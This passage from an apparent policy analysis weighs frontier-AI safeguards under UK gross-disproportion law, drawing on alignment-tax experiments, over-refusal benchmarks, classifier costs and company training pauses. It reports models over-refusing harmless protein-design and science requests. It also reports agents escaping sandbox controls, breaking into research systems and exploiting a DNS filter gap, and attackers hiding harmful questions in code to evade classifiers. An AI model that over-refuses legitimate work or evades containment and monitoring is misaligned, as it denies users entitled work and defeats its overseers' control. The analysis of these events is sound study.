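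Those resources are the only clear cost in their account. They treat one loss of quality as a risk rather than a cost. Training on human ratings can make a model more sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what they want to hear, and the responsible person may choose to accept that risk. If sycophancy misled a patient about a symptom, it would be a harm to weigh against the safeguard's benefits, like the new dangers that HSE told inspectors to subtract. If it only irritated users, the developer might lose some sales, which would be a cost.

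Their main complaint is that AI developers write safety cases too late. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that testing the finished engine is only one part of the evidence. Timing also affects how much delay a developer can fairly count against a safeguard. A developer that considers safeguards before training can build many of them without moving the launch date. If it first considers them a week before release, almost any safeguard will delay the launch, but the developer will have caused much of that delay itself.

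### Proposals that count a model's benefits

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) define the cost of reducing a risk as "money, time, or effort", nearly the same words the Court of Appeal used in *Edwards*. That definition covers delay but does not clearly cover lost capability. They treat a model's usefulness separately, as a reason to accept more risk in the first place.

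They describe two ways to account for the cost of safeguards. A regulator could allow more risk where safeguards are expensive, or it could combine a tolerability limit with ALARP, as HSE does. A company whose only effective safeguard would ruin its product might be allowed to release it under the first approach, but would have to wait under the second if the risk was above the limit.

Koessler and colleagues argue that society should consider an activity's benefits when it sets a risk limit, but that a company should not cite those benefits again to excuse a risk above the limit. British military aviation has a similar separation, in which the value of the remaining flights is considered only after the duty-holder has reduced the risk.

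Their practical advice is looser, because they think risk estimates for AI are too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision. They suggest using risk limits mainly to help choose which abilities should trigger extra safeguards. If a trigger seems too lax based on a risk estimate, a company might still keep it because the ability is very useful. That could count the same benefit twice, first in setting the risk limit and then in excusing a breach of it.

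It is also not obvious how to measure the benefits. Koessler and colleagues describe how shipping regulators used data from aviation, which has a good safety record and good statistics, to work out how much benefit should justify one expected death. The regulators measured benefit by airlines' revenue. For AI, revenue would leave out much of what people value most, such as a scientific discovery that earns the developer nothing.

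Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, put the benefits of a model inside the measure of risk. Three of the five researchers list HSE as an affiliation. They define a model's risk as the average consequence of using it:

R = sum of (chance of each situation × chance of each output in that situation × impact of that output)

Harmful results raise R and useful results lower it. A less capable model therefore has a higher R, even if its failures are no more dangerous, because it does less good.

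They apply the method to X-ray images of welds. A human inspector, who they assume never makes a mistake, costs £350 an image. The alternative is to let a model examine every image and call the inspector only when the model reports one of the two more serious defects. They use results from 246 test images to estimate how often the model would be wrong, and add the cost of repairs and of failures such as leaks and ruptures.

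For a sound weld, the average cost was £350 with the inspector and about £44 with the mixed method. For a defective weld, averaged over three types of defect, it was £1,850 with the inspector and about £3,516 with the mixed method, because the model sometimes passed a weld that later failed. The mixed method is cheaper overall if more than about 84.5% of the welds are sound.

If 100 of 1,000 welds are defective, having the inspector check every image costs about £276,000 more on the sound welds but avoids about £167,000 of losses on the defective ones. Di Francesco and colleagues would choose the mixed method, which saves about £109,000 overall. If all the avoided losses were harm to people, a disproportion factor of 2 would raise them to £333,000, and the operator would have to keep the inspector checking every image. But some of the losses are repair bills and damaged equipment, which the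 factor would not multiply, so the answer depends on how much of the total is injury and death.

The same issue arises with testing. They estimate that further tests of the model would be worth up to £5,107 for 100 images showing the defect that costs the most to repair, and they consider the risk ALARP once further testing would cost more than it is worth. This is an ordinary cost-benefit rule, whereas the legal test could require the operator to spend more than £5,107 wherever people's safety was at stake.

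The method helps developers because it counts a model's usefulness without a separate argument about forgone capability. Its disadvantage is that it makes money and safety interchangeable. A pound saved on an inspector's fee can offset a pound of the value assigned to a possible death, and the courts' test was meant to prevent trading the two equally.

### When the possible harm seems infinite

All of these calculations assume that the harm is finite. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, the severity "would appear to be infinite".

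If the harm is infinite, any safeguard that makes it even slightly less likely has an infinite benefit. No loss of capability could then be grossly disproportionate to that benefit, so the gross disproportion test would require the developer to adopt every such safeguard, including never releasing the model.

Feakins and colleagues answer that ALARP eases the problem because it lets a developer stop when further improvement would be grossly disproportionate. This doesn't work if the severity is infinite, since nothing is disproportionate to an infinite benefit. They also call for a rigorous assessment of the particular system. This is more useful because it might show that the chance is zero or that a safeguard would not change it.

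It is better to treat the harm as enormous but finite. At the £2.5 million that British pipeline operators use for preventing a death, 8 billion lives are worth £20,000 trillion. A safeguard that cuts the chance of losing them all by one in a million is therefore worth £20 billion, or £2.50 for each person alive. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer might have to give up £200 billion. If the safeguard cuts the chance by one in a billion, the limit with the same factor is £200 million. Counting future generations would raise these figures, though HSE's discount rate of 1.5% would keep them finite if the loss stayed the same size each year.

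This makes the calculation possible but not very useful. Nobody can test whether a filter reduces the chance of extinction by one in a million or one in a billion, and the limit differs by a factor of 1,000 between the two. The £2.5 million value is also doubtful at this scale because it reflects small risks to individuals.

A court might avoid the calculation by asking whether there is a real risk. In *R v Porter* (2008), which concerned a small boy who jumped from some steps at school, the Court of Appeal held that section 3 covers real risks, not fanciful or hypothetical ones. Section 3 therefore doesn't cover a catastrophe that somebody has only imagined. The ruling gives less protection to a developer whose own safety documents discuss how its models might escape human control, because a prosecutor could quote them.

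A safeguard can also increase the chance of catastrophe. If a careful developer waits, a careless rival may take the lead, or researchers may lose a tool they would have used to make later models safer. If the harm is infinite on both sides, the formula gives no answer. If the harm is finite, a developer could subtract the added danger from the safeguard's benefit, but it should have to give evidence of that danger. Koessler and colleagues warn of a related trap, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

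Ziosi and colleagues doubt that ordinary cost-benefit analysis suits these decisions, because the risks are so uncertain and some harms are hard to express in numbers. They list several alternatives, including robust decision making, which planners use for climate risks. Planners test each option against many possible futures instead of calculating one average. For an AI model, this approach might favour a release to vetted users first, because the loss would be modest if the model proved safe and the developer could still withdraw access if it did not. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether any of these methods works for frontier AI.

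Setting a maximum probability of catastrophe would avoid giving catastrophe a monetary value, but the maximum would still be hard to choose. Koessler and colleagues report that the Dutch nuclear regulator requires an accident that would kill 100 times as many people to be 10,000 times less likely. For 1,000 deaths, the limit is one in a billion a year. Extended to the world's population, the same rule would permit a probability of less than one in a billion trillion a year, which no developer could demonstrate by testing a model. A regulator that wanted to allow any releases would have to set a higher limit and defend it in public. Koessler and colleagues would rather leave that choice to regulators than to companies, because companies do not bear most of the harm.

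## Experiments that measure how much capability safety measures cost

A developer that wants to cite lost capability as a cost must first show that a safeguard makes its model less capable. Researchers usually measure this by giving the model the same test with and without the safeguard. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as the drop in score.

The effect of safety measures on capability has varied since the first experiments. In 2022, OpenAI found that InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard language tests. OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing some of the original training text into the new training. In the same year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used human ratings to train models of several sizes to be helpful and harmless. This training made the small models less capable and the large ones somewhat more capable. *A Comprehensive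 Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Lin and colleagues later found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging two versions of a model was the best remedy, though a slight loss remained.

A developer therefore can't take a figure from a small model, or from an old training method, and assume that its own model would lose as much capability.

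### Safety training and reasoning

Much of the recent work is about reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested three of these models, each with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained each model on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses, using two kinds of data, DirectRefusal and SafeChain. In DirectRefusal, the reasoning is always the single line "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the model reasons at length about the request before it declines.

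They then gave the models two mathematics tests and a graduate-level science test, along with 1,000 new harmful questions. Another model judged whether the answers to those questions were harmful. The main results are for a model called s1.1-32B:

| Version | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model, no safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
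| With SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than the ordinary model it came from. SafeChain lowered the reasoning score by only seven points, but nearly a third of the answers were still harmful.

The other two models took only the science test. With SafeChain, one model lost one point, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other lost eight points, and its harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. No disproportion factor could make using SafeChain on that second model compulsory, because it reduced capability with no measured safety benefit.

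Some of these differences are based on very few questions. One of the mathematics tests has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40% to 30% with SafeChain represents three problems. On the larger test, which has 500 problems and so gives better evidence, the score fell from 91.6% to 87.4%.

Huang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers. They warned that their results might not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and is rewarded for good ones. *Beyond SFT* (2025) compared the two methods on several families of models. Supervised fine-tuning again damaged reasoning, while reinforcement learning improved both reasoning and safety. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes a related method meant to avoid damaging reasoning. It starts with a short round of supervised training, selects questions of moderate difficulty, and then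 rewards the model for answers that a program can check.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several simpler remedies, including training on shorter reasoning examples and freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning.

Researchers who propose a method have an interest in showing that it works, so a developer would need to try these remedies on its own model. It would also need to check scores on individual tests as well as the average. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026), a study of models with 7 billion parameters, found that a model can do well on a combined benchmark while failing most of the individual tests of its reasoning. The study also found that some of the damage from too much safety training remained after attempts to reverse it.

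### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that removing all material with both good and bad uses would severely reduce a model's value for science, medicine and security.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of a narrower filter. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on equal amounts of text, with different filtering. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list linked to biological weapons. The strictest filter deleted every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. A gentler one passed them to a small classifier, a model trained to sort text, and kept those classified as harmless.

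The unfiltered model averaged 56.05% on four tests of general knowledge and common sense. The four filtered models averaged between 55.53% and 57.88%, and three of them scored higher than the unfiltered one. These averages don't show that filtering improved the models' general ability, because nearly all of the largest gain came from one test, in which the model has to guess the last word of a passage. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, all four filtered models scored between 0.1 and 1.8 points lower than the unfiltered one.

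Filtering was also cheap. Even the most expensive version added only 0.83% to the computing needed for training.

On questions about biology relevant to weapons, the average score fell from 39.7% to about 30%; guessing would give about 25%. O'Brien and colleagues counted this as a gain in safety, but some of the lost knowledge has good uses. For example, one question is about which viruses can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene therapist would want to know. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genomics out of their test of harmless biology because those subjects overlapped too much with the dangerous material, so the measured loss of capability largely excludes the effect on the specialists with the most to lose.

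Filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. This weakens the safeguard, but it also offers a way to reduce the loss of capability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could let trusted users connect the model to a database of the missing material. A virologist would have to apply for access but would not lose the capability permanently.

The models in this experiment were weak for their size and had no training as chatbots. A leading company would have to test whether its own model would lose as little capability, and its tests would need to include the specialist subjects that O'Brien and colleagues left out.

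### Refusals of harmless requests

Over-refusal rates depend heavily on which requests the researchers choose. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates for 100,000 real prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Beam, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), refused 2.3% of them, and two similar models refused 2.7% and 4.3%. Some of the prompts may have been harmful, so some of each model's refusals may have been correct.

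Refusal rates can be much higher when a harmless request looks dangerous. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) covers six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older set of safe questions that contain alarming words. On FalseReject, a newer and harder set, they refused 15.2% to 45.2%. A developer could truthfully quote either result, so a regulator has good reason to ask where the prompts came from.

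Refusals may hinder biologists in particular. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 requests for help with protein design, written in groups of three that described similar tasks but named different proteins. The requests in a group might be for a molecule that binds to a harmless human protein, one that binds to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and one that binds to a bacterial toxin. Individual models refused between 0% and 91.5% of the harmless versions.

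Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the harmless requests, and its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 76.6%. Both models refused every request in the most dangerous group, so there was no measured improvement there. But refusals in the middle group rose from 91.5% to 96.2%.

A single refusal can matter more when a model runs a long series of steps by itself. Weidener and colleagues point out that a protein-design program stops altogether if the model running it declines one step. If a model refused 5% of steps at random, it would finish about 60% of ten-step projects. Real refusals are not random, so some projects would run smoothly and others would fail every time.

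Refusals of coding tasks can be much rarer. *SkillShield* (2026) adds security rules to the instructions of coding agents (models that write and run code) to protect them, and tests different sets of rules on 731 harmless programming tasks. With rules that mostly named specific dangerous commands, the agents refused between 0.11% and 0.14% of tasks on average. Broader principles drawn from earlier failures led to more refusals. In the worst case, one model refused 119 tasks (16.3%), compared with two under the rules that mostly named commands. The researchers did not check whether the agents could still finish the tasks they accepted.

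A single refusal rate can also combine the effects of several safeguards. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* notes that one filter may stop a request before the model answers, the model itself may decline, or another filter may block the finished answer. A developer that wants to cite the capability lost to one filter has to switch off that filter alone and count refusals again. Which safeguard caused the refusals also affects how easily the developer can reverse the loss. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of refusals by Anthropic's models cited safety policy, which they thought was more consistent with a filter than with case-by-case judgement by the model. If they are right, Anthropic could reverse much of the loss by adjusting the filter, without training a new model.

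### Filters that need extra computing

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on the drawbacks of its filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that check users' requests and the model's answers and block material about weapons. The company trained them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

The prototype filters refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot service, which would have made them useless as a product. The researchers then widened the list of permitted subjects, adjusted the threshold for blocking and switched to a smaller model. A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the research, the increase was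 not statistically significant. It was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The filters also added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer users.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a much cheaper design. They compared four systems, including their own version of the older one:

| System | Computing, compared with the older system | Real queries refused |
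|---|---|---|
| Older system, with separate filters for requests and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first, expensive filter if needed | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system reduces extra computing by reusing calculations that the model has already made. A very simple program called a probe checks the model's internal activity for signs of danger while the model writes an answer. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate filter and lets the rest through. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% extra computing when the system protects Claude Opus 4, one of the company's larger models.

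Anthropic also says that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The table shows a smaller fall, from 0.073% of queries with the older design to 0.050% with the new one, or about a third. The system that used the least computing also refused more queries than the two in the middle, so part of the saving in computing came from accepting a few more refusals.

Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% by running the system in the background for a month. Some of the queries it flagged may have been dangerous, so the number of harmless ones was probably lower. But the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate filters did, so the rate among chemists and biologists could be much higher than the average.

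### From a test score to a legal cost

Of these results, only the computing bill is already a cost in the legal sense. Under HSE's rules, the developer still has to show how much profit it lost because of the lower score.

Suppose safety training lowers a model's score on hard mathematics from 91.6% to 87.4%, as it did in SafeChain. If customers' hard mathematics questions resemble those in the test, the model will get 42 more of every 1,000 wrong. If only 5% of all questions are hard mathematics, that is about two more wrong answers per 1,000 questions across the service. Some customers won't notice, some will ask again, and a few may leave.

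The developer might estimate from a trial that the departing customers would cost it £300,000 a month in profit. It might also find that running the model twice on each mathematics question and keeping the better answer restores the old score. If computing for the whole service costs £2 million a month, and mathematics accounts for 5% of that, the second run adds £100,000 a month. The sacrifice is then £100,000 a month, because the developer can pay that to avoid the larger loss.

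The developer should also count only the part of the service that the safeguard affects, just as the Coal Board in *Edwards* should have counted only the roads that needed props.

The company must then compare its safeguard with the best available version. A company that chose the broad security principles in *SkillShield* could not rely on the 119 refused tasks if more specific rules gave as much protection and led to only two refusals. In *RefusalBench*, Claude Opus 4.7 and xAI's Grok 4.20 both refused all of a separate set of 15 plainly harmful requests, but Grok refused only 3% of the harmless ones, against 76.6% for Opus. This suggests that a model can refuse obvious weapons requests without turning away most protein designers. But the 15 requests were direct, and a stricter filter might do better against someone who disguises what they want.

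Estimates of cost also go out of date quickly. For a developer that spends £2 million a month on computing, Anthropic's first filters would have added £474,000 a month, while the later design would add about £20,000. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer could leave out the first version if it prevented less than £47,400 of harm a month, but the later one only if it prevented less than about £2,000. A decision to leave out the filters could therefore have been right in January 2025 and wrong a year later, even if the risk had stayed the same.

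The capability lost to a safeguard can also increase. Refusals jumped between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, a new release from the same company, so a developer can't assume that the loss will stay small once it has fallen.

### Expensive safeguards for a few tasks

In 2026, some people interested in AI safety discussed reserving the most expensive safeguards for the small share of tasks that could lead to a catastrophe. This was meant to get around a common objection to expensive safeguards, that any company that pays for them will lose customers to one that doesn't. The objection assumes that the company applies the safeguards to everything its model does.

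Suppose a safeguard makes a task 100 times as expensive, but only one task in 1,000 needs it. For every 1,000 tasks, the company pays the normal price for 999 and 100 times that price for one. The total is 1,099 times the normal price instead of 1,000 times, an increase of about 10%. The extra money could pay for repeated checks on each action, or for a slower model that the company has tested more thoroughly.

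Some of the dangerous tasks are easy to recognise, such as training a new frontier model or moving a large company's main database. If a developer sold a very reliable service at 100 times the usual price, customers might choose it for their most important work even if no rule required it. Companies could also reorganise their work so that the dangerous steps all go through one place, much as they let only a few employees make payments. Governments might require approved AI systems for certain decisions about developing AI.

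If a safeguard works when used on only a small share of tasks, a developer can cite a much smaller cost as a reason to reject it. A company that rejected a safeguard because it would make the whole service 100 times as expensive would first have to explain why it could not use the safeguard for only one task in 1,000.

Companies already do something similar, running filters on every request and taking more care with their most capable models. But those filters mainly block requests for dangerous information, whereas the proposal also covers legitimate work in which a mistake would be disastrous, such as changing a live database for a nuclear weapons programme.

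The total bill also depends on how many tasks need protection. If one in 100 needs a safeguard that is 100 times as expensive, the bill roughly doubles. Anthropic's probe flagged 5.5% of traffic, and applying such a safeguard to all of it would multiply the bill by more than six. Only 0.05% of traffic remained under suspicion after the second filter, and applying the safeguard to that share would add about 5%. A series of increasingly careful checks might therefore make the safeguard affordable, at least for a danger as specific as chemical weapons. Picking out the dangerous steps in ordinary office work would probably be harder.

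The most serious objection is that the sorting may fail. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who hid a harmful question by scattering its words through computer code. An AI agent with harmful aims of its own could also do damage during a task that nobody marked as important. The developer would therefore still need some protection on everything else, and would have to include its cost.

The method also suits some safeguards better than others. A company can run an extra check on one request in 1,000, but removing virology from a model's training data affects every user of that model. To limit the effect to some users, the company would have to maintain two models.

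### The value of the lost uses and the risk removed

Experiments of this kind don't measure what the lost answers were worth or how much harm the safeguard prevented, and a court would need to know both to apply the legal test.

When a model refuses to design a protein, the scientist may lose a minute rephrasing the request or may abandon a project. *RefusalBench* counts both outcomes the same. But 12 of the 19 models refused fewer than 5% of the harmless requests, so a scientist whose request one model refused could often have used another. The scientist would then have lost the time it took to switch and any difference in quality, and the first model's developer might have lost a customer.

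Developers could learn more from their own records. If a company runs a filter in the background, as Anthropic did, staff can read a sample of the flagged requests and estimate how many came from people doing useful work. Once the filter is active, the company can check whether those users ask again, switch to a cheaper plan or cancel. These checks would miss most of the work's value to the users, but that value does not count under HSE's rules.

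It is even harder to infer actual harm from harmful answers. One of Huang and colleagues' example questions asks for a Spanish swear word, and the judging model classed the correct answer as harmful, although it is unlikely to hurt anyone. O'Brien and colleagues' questions are closer to a serious danger, but they test knowledge of facts. The researchers acknowledge that knowing the right answers is different from being able to help somebody build a weapon.

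DirectRefusal reduced harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%, a cut of almost 99%. Suppose actual harm falls by the same proportion. If the unprotected model would have caused £1,000 of harm a year, the developer would have to accept a loss of up to about £9,900 under a disproportion factor of 10. If it would have caused £1 billion of harm, the limit would be about £9.9 billion. The experiment gives the same result in both cases, so the developer needs separate evidence about who would misuse the model and what they could achieve.

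That evidence also has to account for other models. Three of the models in *RefusalBench* refused only one of 75 attempts to get an answer to the plainly harmful requests. An attacker could switch to one of them as easily as a scientist could. If those models are nearly as good, a refusal elsewhere may do little to hinder the scientist or to prevent harm. If a developer cites these alternatives to argue that its safeguard achieves little, a regulator will probably cite them too when the developer claims that scientists have nowhere else to go.

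## Delayed and restricted releases by AI companies

A company cannot release the same model both on time and late, so the evidence on delay has to come from what companies have done. Most of it concerns OpenAI, which paused parts of its training several times in the second half of 2026 and described what it had paused. It does not appear to have estimated the cost of any of these pauses.

### OpenAI's summer slowdown

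In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The models got past the controls separating them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI reported that it then stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, and checked each piece of work before letting it resume.

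On 7 August, OpenAI also concluded that its unreleased Astra model might have reached "Critical" cyber ability, the highest level in its safety framework. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

During the slowdown, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, and many other jobs were waiting for staff to move them to more secure systems. An estimate based only on the two weeks would miss part of the delay.

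OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not say how much it cost. The only cost figure it published was for monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work being monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the extra computing, so the company bears the cost and could count it in the legal test.

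OpenAI's researchers kept working while the large run was on hold. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company ran more experiments per researcher in mid-August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. These experiments may have been small, and we can infer little from their number about the value of the large run. But counting two weeks of salaries and processor time as wasted would overstate the loss.

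OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier pause in staff access to a model that works on long tasks. The model had failed in ways that existing tests missed, and OpenAI used some of the lost time to build new, reusable tests from those failures.

### The September pause

On 20 September, an AI agent was training on a search task with a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filter for DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

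OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's conditions for restarting, which were to confirm that it had closed the gap and to run further tests that attacked its own system. OpenAI says the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. It stopped the affected run first and the rest later, so much of the work may have stopped for less than 11 days.

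ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers kept running while OpenAI paused training of its frontier models, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Existing customers therefore lost nothing immediately, and any loss came from waiting longer for new models.

According to the same report, OpenAI would not restart the run in which the agent escaped. It planned a new run with more measures to keep the model on task. Any progress from the old run was lost, while other runs could continue after the pause. OpenAI could count the expense of retraining as a cost of discarding the run, but a regulator might answer that a working filter would have avoided that expense.

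On 30 November, OpenAI said that pausing had carried a competitive cost, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post. It's unclear whether or how OpenAI measured this cost.

### The limits that remained

The pause ended, but OpenAI kept tighter controls, which it described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Its frontier training now runs without internet access, behind three layers of isolation. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release.

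These controls impose continuing costs, since every later model has to go through them. They could also shorten some future pauses, because with a central switch, staff can stop a suspicious job immediately and investigate it while other work continues.

False alarms will still cause some delay. Fortune (2026) reported in August that, under that month's procedures, staff had to pause the run unless they could establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. In September, the stop took about five times as long.

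OpenAI told the Associated Press that it expected to "hit pause" again, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. A company that expects interruptions can allow for them in its schedule and contracts. Anthropic's original policy committed it to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause, but a later version left this out, according to Collman, Rogero and Brewer in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. If a developer promised customers a launch date with no allowance for safety problems, a court could reasonably ask how much of the loss from a delay the developer had brought on itself.

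Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web. But its models had also escaped during outside security tests, and 北京商报 reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training. These changes delay product features as well as models, but a list of launch dates would not show them as a pause.

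### Releases to selected users

A company can also give a model to a few users first. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on an index of model ability on 28 October 2026, while only selected users had access, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026). The score does not measure what Google lost in sales.

Safety is only one reason to limit access. A company may also be short of processors or want feedback from a few customers before a wider launch, and a delay for those reasons is not a cost of safety.

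Three weeks later, Google released another model, Gemini 4 Neon. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Someone who could not get Carbon in October had therefore lost a few weeks of better answers, and could choose among several strong models by mid-November.

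OpenAI uses restricted access as a lasting safeguard. It offers stronger abilities to vetted security specialists through a programme called Daybreak, and to vetted life scientists through a model called Rosalind. 日本時事新聞 reports that the latest version of Rosalind costs three times as much as the previous one. The higher price could offset some of the revenue OpenAI loses by turning customers away, although part of the increase may reflect a better model. Under HSE's rules, OpenAI would have to subtract any extra profit the restriction made possible from the restriction's cost.

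Vetting also changes who bears the loss. A hospital laboratory that passes the checks gets the model on the first day, but an independent researcher without an employer to vouch for them may never get it, even if the average user waits only a month.

### Thirty days at the current pace

Two trends published by Epoch AI, a research group, help show how much a delay matters. In its September 2026 data, the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many tests, had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score falls about 13-fold a year.

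For a delay of *d* days, the two calculations are

points = 14 × d / 365

fall in cost = 1 − 13^(−d/365)

| Delay | Progress at the frontier | Fall in the cost of a given score |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 0.4 points | 7% |
| 14 days | 0.5 points | 9% |
| 30 days | 1.2 points | 19% |
| 90 days | 3.5 points | 47% |

If a 30-day pause delayed all of a company's work, its best model would be about 1.2 points behind where it would otherwise have been. OpenAI's summer pause stopped only some of its training, so the figure of 0.5 points may overstate the effect of the two weeks. It may also understate the effect of the whole slowdown, because the largest run was on hold for longer. If progress is now twice as fast as the trend, the loss in points doubles.

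A model released 30 days late enters a market where the same score costs 19% less to reach, which may force the developer to charge less. This does not mean that the developer loses 19% of its profit, because some of the fall comes from better methods and cheaper computing that also reduce its own costs. A customer who can postpone a task for 30 days will also pay less for it, which partly makes up for the wait.

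### Is the output lost or only late?

HSE lets a company count little more than interest and some running costs when its output is delayed rather than lost, so a developer has a strong reason to argue that a delay destroys output. It can point to how quickly models go out of date. Carbon led its index at the end of October, and by 18 November two rivals' models were ahead of Google's newest. So a late launch shortens a model's time on the market, and customers who go to a rival during the delay may not come back.

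The opposing argument is that after a delay, people can still use the model for most of what they wanted. A chemist can start a search for a new drug a month later, and a company can translate its manuals in November instead of October. Astra was not lost either, because OpenAI had a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market by mid-November.

A delayed release can come too late for some uses, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software before an attacker does, but giving early access to the users who need it most urgently can reduce this loss.

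A pause in training also affects later models. Suppose a 30-day pause sets back every later model by 30 days. It is fair to call this "deferral", since each model still arrives, but on any given day users have a model about 1.2 points weaker than they would have had. This continues until the developer catches up. If the gap closes steadily over six months, the total effect is the same as having a model 0.6 points weaker for six months.

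A developer cannot save unused processor time for later, unlike the oil in HSE's platform example, so it loses any hours its processors stand idle during a pause. If it uses them for safety research or for answering customers, it loses only the difference in value between that work and the training it postponed.

When a customer moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, OpenAI permanently loses a sale, but the customer still gets an answer. Under HSE's rules, the company's loss is the one that counts, and it can therefore be much larger than the public's.

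On this evidence, a short pause in training looks mostly like a delay rather than a loss, provided the runs resume and the processors do other useful work in the meantime. The case for counting a loss is stronger when a developer holds back a finished model while a rival launches. Even then, the developer should count only the sales it cannot recover as lost, and the rest as delayed.

### Safety rules that depend on competitors

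If competitors' behaviour affects how much a company loses by delaying a release, the company might write that into its own safety rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all done so in some form.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and requires safeguards for a model with "Critical" capability even during development. However, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* linked the clause to growing competitive pressure.

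OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the clause may change or disappear.

Anthropic's 2025 policy contained a similar exception. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because its contribution to the total risk would then be small. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Axios reported that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued.

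Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is the least specific of the three. It states that some safeguards have much less value to society unless the whole industry adopts them, and that the company's own adoption may depend on what others do.

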